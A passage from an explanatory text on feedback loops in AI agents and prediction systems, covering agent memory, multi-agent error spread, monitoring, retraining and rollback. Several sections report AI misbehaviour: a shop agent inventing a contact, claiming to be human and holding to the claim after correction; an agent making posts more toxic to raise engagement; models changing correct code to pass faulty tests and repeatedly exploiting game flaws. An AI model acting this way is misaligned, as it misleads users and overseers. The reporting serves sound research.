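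The misread invoice produces no signal that something is wrong, so high repair rates for failed commands are little evidence that an agent would correct it. Agents may also be poor at finding such mistakes by rereading their own work. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere.

### The shop agent's imaginary contact

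In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a version of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices, message customers and keep notes. Anthropic published its own account of the experiment, Project Vend, that June.

On 31 March the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent said it might look for other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver goods to customers itself, in a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry parcels, and the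 agent then tried to send many emails to the company's security team.

The agent's notes then described another invented event, a meeting at which the security team said that someone had altered the agent as an April Fool's joke so that it would believe it was human. The agent gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop normally.

The false conversation led to a quarrel with a real supplier, and the claim to be a person led to promises and emails. The employee corrected the agent early, but it treated the correction as a dispute and kept the false premise. Anthropic could not fully explain why the episode began or how the agent recovered. This happened in a single run of a model that newer ones have replaced, so it does not show how often such episodes happen.

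### Feedback within one run

Alexander Pan and colleagues described such loops in a 2024 paper on what they called *in-context reward hacking*. In their best-known example, an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter reads its earlier posts and rewrites them to be more controversial. Engagement rises, but the posts also become more toxic. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, explains that the model's behaviour changes in such a loop because its input text changes, while its parameters stay fixed. The loop is therefore much faster than one that depends on retraining the model on AI-written text.

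Newer models still do this in some evaluations. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming tasks in which some of the automatic tests were wrong, so a correct program failed them. A model should keep a correct program, but even the latest models often changed their code to fit the faulty tests.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of text games containing an exploitable flaw. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had 20 runs. They often needed several wins and losses to find the flaw, but after exploiting it once, they almost certainly did so again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never exploited it in this setting. The repetition is consistent with a feedback loop in which a model sees in the running record that the trick worked and uses it again. However, a model that found the trick by reasoning would also repeat it, and the experiment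 did not remove the earlier games from the record to distinguish between these explanations.

### Returning to a clean state

If the running record contains the error, one remedy is to go back to a point before it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the agent's record and its working environment as the agent runs. Restoring only the record would leave the wrong email in the drafts folder, and restoring only the environment would leave the wrong figure in the record. The agent then resumes from the earlier point with information about its failed attempt. Across several models and tasks, this raised the success rate and the share of requirements met, compared with the alternatives tested.

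Saved states reduce the work an agent must repeat after an error. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each 99 per cent reliable. An agent that checks its work only at the end and restarts from the beginning after an error needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. An agent that checks every ten steps and repeats only the faulty ten needs about 111 steps on average. Both figures assume that the checks find every error, because the agent can return to a saved state only after an error is detected.

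Restarting an agent too readily wastes work, because agents repair many errors on their own. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor to judge, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. It identified 59 to 75 per cent of the errors that agents failed to repair, depending on the model, compared with 44 to 57 per cent when they asked a language model to make the same judgement. They did not test whether intervening at those moments would have helped agents complete more tasks.

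### What agents store between tasks

An agent's memory can carry a mistake from one task to hundreds of others. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, mostly using the small model GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path and the third identified attacks on computer networks. For each new task, the agent looked up one to four similar past tasks and used its earlier answers as examples.

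The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. This is useful if the stored answer is right, but if it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may store the new wrong answer too. To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers ran the driving agent again with correct paths in place of its own stored ones. When the agent stored everything it did, the gap between the two versions widened as the run continued.

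They compared several rules for what to keep. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Rule for the memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add tasks that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add tasks whose answer is correct | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
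| Add correct tasks, and delete those that proved poor examples | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Use a language model both to approve and to delete | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing for all three agents, though only slightly for network attacks. Selective storage made the largest difference. Deletion helped further when the judge was reliable, because it removed records that agents had looked up repeatedly without doing well. With a language model as the judge, deletion cut the score for network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1, because the model's misjudgements also removed good examples.

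The researchers got their best results by using the answer key to decide which answers were correct, so those results reflect what a perfect checker could achieve. A firm whose agent reads invoices has no answer key, but it could have a person check a sample, or store only results that agree with the bank statement.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Many agents condense past tasks into written lessons and revise those lessons as new tasks come in, so each version is the input for the next. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this process can damage a memory even when every experience it is based on is correct.

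One experiment used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without a memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6 per cent of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds.

Testing a model only on puzzles it has just solved exaggerates the fall in its success rate, since some of those successes were luck. The team's larger test, on 33 puzzles over ten runs, gives a better estimate. The model solved 58.5 per cent of puzzles per attempt without a memory and 38.5 per cent after ten rounds of memory rewriting.

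Stronger models also showed the pattern when an agent had full control of its own memory:

| Model | Accuracy with no memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Rewriting did not always cancel the benefit of memory, since Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its degraded memory than with none. The lessons mainly went wrong when the model grouped puzzles that needed different methods, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted a lesson too closely to the few examples it had seen.

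To find which part of the process did the damage, Zhang and colleagues changed what GPT-5.4 could do at each update.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons after reading the old ones, but not edit them | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

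In Zhang and colleagues' results, rereading old lessons seems at least as damaging as rewriting them, which they call the most damaging single step. Banning edits recovered 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well recovered another 20. In terms of the error rule, hiding the lessons cuts the return path, so a faulty lesson can no longer shape the next one.

Xiong and colleagues found that storing everything did harm, but their agents stored their own mistakes too, while the stored solutions in Zhang's test were correct. Both results support keeping original records that someone has checked. In the invoice example, the memory would hold the invoice, with its provenance, instead of a sentence about what the supplier charges. Zhang and colleagues concede that agents will eventually need to condense raw records, because the collection cannot grow forever.

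### Messages between agents

Developers often split a task among several agents, hoping that one will catch another's mistakes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) found that the gains from using several agents were often minimal on popular benchmarks. The study classified failures by closely examining 150 transcripts, then labelled more than 1,600 from seven systems. It grouped the failures into faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

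The third agent in the invoice example is a case of poor checking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident forecast even though the later agents never checked whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. In another case, agents criticised one another's forecasts and persuaded the minority with the correct forecast to change it.

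Early agreement also makes agents less responsive to evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that when agents in a debate settled on an answer too soon, they later ignored a tool's result in 11.6 per cent of cases, 2.8 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. They ignored a correction in 16.5 per cent of cases, 1.6 times the usual rate.

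Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in teams of agents and fitted a model of its spread. While few agents rely on the claim, the share who do, s, changes each round roughly as

s(next) = (1 − δ + βρ) × s(now)

Here β is the chance that a message containing the claim makes its reader rely on it, δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, and ρ depends on who reads whose messages. If five agents all read one another, ρ is 4. The expression in brackets is the gain. With β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the values fitted to teams that communicated freely, the gain is about 2.5, so the claim spreads quickly until nearly every agent relies on it.

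In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is 0 because nothing returns, so the formula predicts no growth. A false claim can still travel the whole chain, a risk the formula doesn't capture. With the 92 per cent chance of adoption fitted to layered teams, the claim would survive three hand-offs 78 per cent of the time.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured wrong final answers instead of repeated claims in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, and the danger looked smaller. They tested six ways of organising a team of agents on questions that require facts from several documents, using three open Qwen models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when they put a factual error into the input that all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error.

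The agents that still had the correct input probably outweighed the one that did not. A team therefore gives some protection when one agent misreads the invoice, if the others can read it, but little when the invoice itself is wrong. The effect of a shared error also depended on the team's structure. One model's accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent when all its agents exchanged messages, but only from 34 to 28 per cent when they worked in rounds of feedback.

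### Checks between agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 configurations with the same tools and computing budget. Errors grew 17.2-fold relative to a single agent when agents worked separately and their results were combined without checking, and 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked the results first. These figures refer to errors in the agents' transcripts. They cannot be multiples of the task failure rate, because a 17.2-fold increase on a failure rate of only 6 per cent would exceed 100 per cent.

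A coordinator also uses part of the budget. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, all the teams did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, the team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better. For a task like the invoice report, a firm might do best with one agent and a separate check of its figures.

Xie and colleagues' program traces each claim back through the agents' messages and steps in when a doubtful claim starts to spread. It does not change how the agents work together. It kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs.

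Yu and colleagues instead gave one agent fresh evidence, in the form of documents retrieved using the original question. They chose the agent using measurements of how each one responds to errors. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than for a team without retrieval, and the team processed 16 per cent more text. Giving the documents to every agent was more accurate on two of the three models, though only slightly on one of them, and required processing nearly twice as much text. In a separate test, they disabled some agents' instructions, which cut accuracy from 32 to 17 per cent. Restoring the instructions of one well-chosen agent brought it back to 31 per cent.

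## Monitoring, randomised checks and retraining

An organisation that acts on predictions can find out who uses them, monitor their accuracy, keep some cases free of their influence, retrain the model, and undo the damage when something goes wrong. Each method catches errors that the others miss. Operators would normally use them in roughly this order, because it is hard to monitor or repair an output without knowing where it is used.

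### Undeclared users

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google gave an early account of this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that software built in a hurry causes later. One source is what the paper calls *undeclared consumers*. A team writes its model's scores to a shared file, and another team uses them as an input without telling anyone. Any change to the first model then also changes the second system, and the people who run the second system may not know why.

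The paper also describes two kinds of feedback loop. A *direct* loop runs through a model's own training data, as when a bank learns about repayment only from applicants it approved. In a *hidden* loop, two systems affect each other through the outside world. On a shopping page, for example, one system may choose the products and another the reviews. If the first improves, customers click on different reviews, and the second learns from those clicks. The systems may belong to different companies, as the two booksellers' pricing programs did. Sculley and colleagues warn that loops are harder to detect when they work slowly, for instance because the owners rarely update the model.

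The simplest safeguard is to make other teams ask for access to a model's output, which gives the owner a list of users. The list covers users inside the organisation but misses hidden loops, because nobody needs permission to react to a price on a website.

### Provenance and data validation tools

In 2015 programmers had tools that made it easy to trace which parts of a program depended on which others, but Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools for data were far less common. Several *lineage* tools now log each job that runs and the datasets it reads and writes. OpenLineage, an open standard for such logs, lets tools from different suppliers record this information in the same format. An engineer can then trace a dataset back to its sources or forward to everything that depends on it. If a model's training data come from the model's own scores, the log shows this direct loop.

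Lineage tools miss whatever happens outside the logged systems, such as a clerk copying a score into a spreadsheet or a home buyer reading a Zestimate. They also record where a figure came from but not whether it is right, though knowing the origin can be enough to raise a doubt. Robodebt's collectors received bare numbers. Sculley and colleagues criticise systems that store predictions this way and recommend attaching information about the model that produced them.

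Data validation tools check the values themselves. TensorFlow Data Validation, which Google released as free software in 2018, summarises each new batch of data and compares it with a description of what the batch should contain, such as the type and range of each column. It would catch a file with a missing column or one in which every income had lost a zero, but not the agent's misread invoice or Robodebt's averaged incomes, because those figures were plausible.

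Neither kind of tool covers loops that run through people's behaviour, but an operator can look for them by simulation. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems*, a summary by the researchers involved, describes a program called FairSense that simulates many possible futures for a system and its surroundings before anyone uses the system. FairSense then tests which assumptions affect the results most, and these are the quantities worth monitoring. However, a simulation includes only the loops its builders thought of.

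### Drift tests and control charts

*Drift* is a change over time in a system's data, or in the relation between its inputs and outcomes. A hospital's patients may get older, or a new treatment may make the same illness less dangerous. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates patients' risk from heart surgery. It soon became outdated because patients' outcomes improved quickly, but its replacement took 13 years to appear.

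Even a new model can be out of date. Suppose the rate of a complication rises by one percentage point a year, from 10 to 14 per cent over the five years of data used to build a model. The model predicts the average, 12 per cent, which was correct in the middle year. When the hospital starts using it the year after the data end, the true rate is 15 per cent.

The quickest drift tests compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. They give an early warning because they don't require outcomes, which may take years to observe for a loan or a school career. But inputs can change without making the predictions worse, and the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs look the same. Sculley and colleagues suggest also comparing the average prediction with the average outcome. This is a useful check, although a model that gave everybody the average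 risk would pass it.

A *control chart* separates a lasting change from ordinary fluctuation. One common type, the CUSUM chart, adds up small deviations until they pass a limit. Suppose a hospital expects 40 of every 100 patients flagged by its model to return within 30 days. For each flagged patient, the chart adds 0.4 if the patient stays out of hospital and subtracts 0.6 if the patient returns, and the total never goes below zero. If 40 in 100 return, the additions and subtractions balance on average. If only 30 in 100 return, the total rises by about 0.1 per flagged patient.

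With an alarm limit of 20, the hospital would notice the change after a little under 200 flagged patients and get a false alarm roughly once every 1,700 flagged patients. Halving the limit would cut the delay to under 100 patients but cause a false alarm about every 450. A small hospital may therefore have to choose between slow detection and frequent false alarms.

When monitoring raises an alarm, staff still have to find the cause. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal behaviour. In the model's first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one case. The figure jumped to 136 in February 2021, after the hospital began using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it was 22.

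Sculley and colleagues also recommend *action limits*, which trigger an alert when a system does something extreme. One example is a price ceiling, which the two booksellers' programs lacked. Such limits miss errors that stay within a normal range, such as slightly inflated house prices.

### Alarms set off by useful models

A control chart can signal a problem when an intervention is working, as in the blood pressure example. If the hospital offers each flagged patient a follow-up appointment within five days, and this prevents half of the readmissions, the chart reaches its limit after about 100 patients and signals that the model is failing.

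If the hospital then changes the expected rate to 20 in 100, the chart can also miss a real failure. Suppose the model deteriorates until only 20 of 100 flagged patients would return without help. Doctors notice that its warnings are poor and stop booking the appointments. The chart still records 20 in 100 and raises no alarm, although the model is now half as good at finding patients at risk.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared ways around this problem in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, using the same kind of readmission model. They simulated a sudden fall in its accuracy in twelve settings, varying the size of the fall, the patients it affected and whether it concerned those with or without follow-up appointments. A naive monitoring chart, which used the recorded outcomes unadjusted, was the fastest to raise an alarm when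 the change affected all patients, but partly because follow-up had already lowered its readings before the model's accuracy fell. In other settings it was among the slowest.

The methods that corrected for treatment were more consistent. One kind used inverse probability weighting, the correction described earlier for hospital records. The most sensitive kind used a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment. It compared each patient's outcome with the forecast for the care they received, and checked whether the forecasts were too confident for any group. This method needs no weights, because an appointment changes which forecast the chart uses.

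For this model, Feng and colleagues favoured a version of the second method that uses ordinary hospital records, without randomising anyone. Like the weighting, it can go wrong if doctors acted on something the records leave out. An alarm could also mean the forecasts had been too confident from the start, so a hospital might have to recalibrate the model before monitoring it.

Even with good monitoring, the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes can be ambiguous. Davis and colleagues also tracked Vanderbilt's version of LACE+, a readmission model used to judge the quality of care. In the last year of the study, readmissions seemed to be falling relative to the number predicted. The hospital may have been preventing more of them, or the model may have begun to overstate the risk. To tell which, a hospital needs to know how many patients would have been readmitted without its efforts.

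### Holdout groups and random exploration

A holdout group supplies that information directly, because chance decides which cases go without the model's help. The number of cases needed depends on the event rate, p, and the acceptable margin of error, m. At 95 per cent confidence it is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating an event rate of 40 per cent with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 369 untreated cases. A hospital that flags 50 patients a week and holds back one in ten would need about 74 weeks to collect them. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

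The holdout group also harms some patients. If treatment halves the event rate, 369 untreated patients have about 148 events, compared with 74 if all of them had been treated. A smaller holdout group limits the harm but gives the hospital a less precise estimate of how well its model works, and it may take so long to fill that the model or the patients have changed in the meantime.

When an organisation refuses people because of a model's predictions, it cannot see whether those predictions were right. To find out, it has to approve some randomly chosen people the model would refuse, which engineers call *random exploration*. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and a bank approves the 600 with the best scores, of whom 540 repay. It also approves a random 5 per cent of the other 400, which is 20 people, and 14 of them repay. Each of these 20 had a 1 in 20 chance of approval, so each counts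 for 20 applicants. The bank therefore estimates that 280 of the 400 would have repaid, which makes 820 of all 1,000 applicants, or 82 per cent. Using only the 600 approved by score would give an estimate of 90 per cent.

The estimate of 280 is rough because it relies on only 20 loans. The margin of error for the lower group is about 20 percentage points either way, and one more default would lower the estimate by 20 people. By a common rule of thumb for unequal weights, the bank's 620 records give about the same precision as 116 equally weighted ones. Approving more applicants at random would reduce the error but lead to more defaults.

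*Bandit algorithms* adjust how much they explore as they learn, trying uncertain options more often and dropping those that do badly. Sculley and colleagues consider them the theoretically correct solution for direct feedback loops. They add that the algorithms may not scale to the very large number of choices in many real systems, where simple randomisation or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence may be more practical.

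### When withholding is unethical

An operator can most easily defend a holdout group when nobody knows whether acting on the prediction helps and the people in the group have little to lose. If good evidence shows that a sepsis warning saves lives, hiding it from doctors to get cleaner data puts patients' lives at risk. A video site that shows some users unsorted recommendations takes no comparable risk. Patients whose doctors don't see a score should still get all ordinary care.

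Scarcity can make randomisation fairer. Suppose a hospital has 60 follow-up appointments for 100 flagged patients with similar risks. Forty will go without however it chooses, so a lottery provides a comparison group without reducing the number who get help. An operator can also randomise only the cases close to the model's cut-off, where the benefit of acting is usually most in doubt, but this gives no information about the highest-risk cases.

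In fraud detection, the ethical problem is reversed because being checked is a burden. To learn how many mistakes occur among people a model rates as low risk, a benefit office has to check some of them at random. These checks are easier to justify if payments continue in the meantime. The Dutch childcare system stopped payments as soon as the model selected a family, so even a random check could have done serious harm.

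Before launching a system, an organisation can run a silent trial, like those described for hospitals. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *High Time for Pathology AI* for programs that examine tissue samples. Patients lose nothing in the trial, and it can measure delays, technical failures and accuracy on new cases. Yousef and colleagues caution that it cannot show how a program affects decisions, workload or patients' health.

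### How often to retrain

Jenkins and colleagues compare policies for updating a medical prediction model, and the same choices face operators in other fields.

| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | Cheap and easy to explain | Can quickly become inaccurate |
| Update when there is an opportunity, as with EuroSCORE | Needs little work | May leave a known fault in place for years |
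| Update at fixed intervals, as with QRISK, a British heart-risk score | Limits how old the model can get | Can still drift between updates |
| Monitor continuously and update when needed | Avoids unnecessary updates | Needs funding and a steady supply of data |
| Update continuously | Responds fastest | Can give the same patient a different risk from one day to the next |

Some researchers argue for moving towards continuous updating, to shorten the delay between a change in the data and a response to it. They suggest testing each version of a model on the next patient before using that patient's record to update it. Continuous updating suits drift with an outside cause, such as a better surgical technique. When the model itself causes the change, faster retraining only speeds up the feedback loop. In intensive care simulations where doctors believed false alarms, regular updating did more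 harm than leaving the model alone.

### Retraining towards a stable point

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse when repeated retraining converges. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their analysis, the data depend on the model in use, so each round of retraining fits a new model to data influenced by the previous one. A *stable point* is a model that is already the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model.

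For example, suppose a video site predicts how many hours a day people will spend watching a video, and promotes it accordingly. Without promotion, they would watch it for 10 hours. Each predicted hour leads to enough promotion to add half an hour:

hours watched = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

The site starts with a prediction of 10, and after each round it uses the hours watched as its next prediction.

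| Round | Prediction | Hours watched | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 19.69 | 0.31 |

The stable point is 20, because a prediction of 20 leads to 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 hours. The error halves each round, so the gain in the error rule is 0.5. If each predicted hour added a full hour of viewing, the error would stay at 10 forever and there would be no stable point. If it added 1.2 hours, the predictions would run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing.

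*Sensitivity*, ε, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. It is the largest distance that the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this distance as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of earth. Retraining is certain to converge on a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

γ and β describe the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply as a model moves away from the best fit, so the model moves less when the data change. A large β means that a small change in the data can change the loss a great deal. The gain is at most εβ/γ. In the video example, the site minimises the squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so ε only has to be below 1, and it is 0.5.

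If any part of the condition fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case in which retraining never settles. In their simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 for ever, much like the blood pressure model that hospitals kept recalibrating.

### Stable points that do harm

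A stable model makes accurate predictions about a world it helped to shape, but that world may still be a bad one. The hospital that refused ECMO to transplant patients reached a stable point when its model predicted that none of them would survive. In the video example, half of the 20 hours come from the site's own promotion.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that at the stable point the model forecasts heads 75 per cent of the time, and heads comes up 75 per cent of the time. A model that forecast 83 per cent would push the true rate up to 77 per cent. Its forecasts would be too high, but the coin would be easier to predict, and the average squared error would fall slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183. When the loss is sufficiently well behaved, the two models are never far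 apart. But there may be reason for caution about the more accurate one, since it gains accuracy by making the coin more biased. A lender's model could similarly gain accuracy by pushing borrowers towards default, because borrowers who are certain to default are easier to predict.

Retraining also leaves a faulty model in use until the loop settles. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which each new model soon has the same problem as the last. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, propose adjusting a model in small steps that keep its error below a chosen limit throughout, even as its predictions change outcomes. They tested the method in numerical experiments on predicting loan defaults.

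### Stable signals

The 2020 condition covers only models with a weak influence on their data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines models with a strong influence. It divides an outcome into a *stable signal*, the part that would exist without the model, and feedback from the prediction. In the video example, the signal is 10 hours and the feedback strength is 0.5.

Two rounds of retraining are enough to find the feedback strength and the signal. The first three predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, so the changes are 5 and 2.5. Dividing the second change by the first gives the feedback strength, 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 10 from 15 gives the signal, 10. The site can then calculate the stable point, 20, instead of waiting to reach it. The signal is also how much people would watch the video without promotion, which may matter more to the site than the stable point.

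The calculation assumes that nothing else changes. If the video becomes a little more popular between rounds, and its signal rises from 10 to 11, the third prediction is 18.5. The same steps give a feedback strength of 0.7 and a stable point of about 27, but the correct figures are 0.5 and 22. Hardt acknowledges that a changing environment breaks the method. A holdout group would avoid this problem because it measures the signal directly.

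Hardt's remedy for strong feedback is *regularisation*, a penalty that shrinks a model's predictions. Statisticians usually use it to stop a model from fitting noise. With a feedback strength of 1.2, the video site's predictions grow without limit. If a penalty divides each new prediction by 1.5, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and the predictions settle at about 33 hours. But when the model predicts 33 hours, people watch for 50, so the stable prediction is a third too low.

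Feedback can distort the predictions for videos but still leave their ranking correct. With a uniform feedback strength of 1.2, a video with twice the signal of another ends up with twice the prediction. Hardt concludes that if a click depends 90 per cent on a site's own ranking and 10 per cent on an item's quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. At a gain of 0.9, it takes about 22 rounds to remove nine-tenths of the starting error.

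That reassurance weakens if promotion helps some items more than others, a case the paper also analyses. Suppose one video has a signal of 10 hours and a feedback strength of 0.5, and another has a signal of 8 hours and a strength of 0.7. They settle at 20 and 26.7 hours, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher. In the police example, the equivalent would be a district where each patrol discovers more offences than elsewhere.

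The same mathematics applies to language models that learn from their own text. Suppose 10 per cent of each round's text is human-written and the rest comes from the latest version of the model. If developers discard older data, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by a tenth each round. If they keep everything, and each batch is as large as the original data, about 66 per cent of the gap remains after 100 rounds, because old generated text dilutes the new human text. Keeping old data protected the small language models from collapse, but it also means an early error takes much longer to remove. Hardt's model assumes unlimited data and perfect learning, so it leaves out the loss of rare facts.

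*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers people missing from the training data. In the worst case it examines, an app's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the app's own records make its predictions look accurate. The paper identifies a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, and illustrates its results with data on assigning people to job training.

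### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, their school and their district to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, then labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. A high-risk label was supposed to bring help that kept the pupil in school and so made the warning wrong, which is an example of balancing feedback.

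Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested whether the labels had any effect. The department had no holdout group, but it assigned the labels with a fixed cut-off. Pupils who scored just on either side of it were almost alike, but some were labelled high risk and others moderate, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would come from the label. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity design*.

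Among 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the true effect could have been zero. Being labelled moderate rather than low risk made an estimated difference of 2.2 points, also indistinguishable from zero. These estimates apply to pupils near the cut-offs in districts that used the system, so the effect on those at greatest risk could have been different.

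Several things kept the loop weak. Only about two-thirds of districts logged on to see the scores in a given year. The department recommended that schools begin with high-risk pupils but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department also gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. As a result, no one could learn which kinds of help worked.

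The loop was also slow. The department trained a new model every year on the five most recent groups of pupils whose graduation results it knew. The model for 2020–21 used pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. A warning therefore took about five years to reach the training data, and each year's pupils made up only a fifth of that data. If the label did raise graduation by 4.8 points, adding the first affected group to the data would have raised the next model's estimate for similar pupils by about one point.

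The scores were badly calibrated, and most of the error must have a source other than the warnings. Warnings that helped pupils graduate would make the scores understate their chances, but by at most 12 points. White pupils with scores of around 0.35 in fact graduated 80 per cent of the time, a gap of 45 points. Non-White pupils with the same graduation rate scored about 0.6, so a school that worked through the list from the lowest score up would have helped the White pupils first.

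The scores still ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. But Perdomo and colleagues found that a model using only facts about schools and districts was almost as good at choosing whom to help. Of the 11 per cent of pupils it rated most at risk, 68 per cent graduated on time, compared with 61 per cent of those picked by a model that also used individual records. They conclude that Wisconsin's main difficulty was finding help that works, since the schools that need it are easy to identify.

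### Rolling back a model

When monitoring finds a fault, the operator can *roll back* to an earlier version of the model. This requires a saved copy of each version, its settings and the data it learned from. Speed can matter a great deal. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code, and recommend automatic responses where a human would be too slow.

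Rolling back a model leaves its effects in the records. If a faulty version sent too many patrols to one district for six months, the extra reports remain in the data, and the next model will be trained on them. The operator has to mark the affected records and then drop or reweight them. The older version may also have drifted, so rolling back is usually a temporary measure.

An operator may not have the right to repair a model. Davis and colleagues point out that licences for commercial medical models can forbid hospitals to recalibrate or retrain them, and that hospitals have had to switch off such tools after finding that they had deteriorated. Doctors who rely on a score then need to know that it has been withdrawn and what to use instead.

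### Tracing decisions and telling users

When a model is faulty, the decisions already made with it need correcting too. Suppose a benefit office scored 40,000 claims with a faulty version. If it stored the version number and inputs for each claim, it could rescore them all with the corrected version and find, say, 600 whose result changes. At half an hour each, reviewing those 600 takes 300 hours. Without the stored information, the office would have to spend 20,000 hours reviewing all 40,000 claims or wait for people to complain. It needs to keep the inputs as they were on the day of the decision, because a later correction to the file could hide the reason for the mistake.

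Rescoring does not affect decisions made by undeclared users of the output, or restore what a person lost because of a decision, such as a home. The list of users from the first step is therefore needed again in the last. Sculley and colleagues recommend reporting a failure to every system that uses the output, automatically where possible.

Operators should tell users about corrections as well as faults. Suppose a risk score is always 10 points too high, and another team's model has learned to subtract 10. If the score's owners fix it without telling that team, the second model will keep subtracting 10 and its results will be 10 points too low. Sculley and colleagues suggest giving users a frozen version of the score until they have tested the new one, though a frozen version goes out of date and somebody has to maintain both.

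People who read a model's output also need to be warned when the model changes. When its model has changed, an American surgical risk calculator run by a national quality programme shows a banner that tells users to expect different predictions and asks them to report concerns. Davis and colleagues note that such reports can reveal a failing tool before monitoring does, because doctors may notice that its warnings no longer fit their patients.

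## Legal duties on feedback loops and corrections

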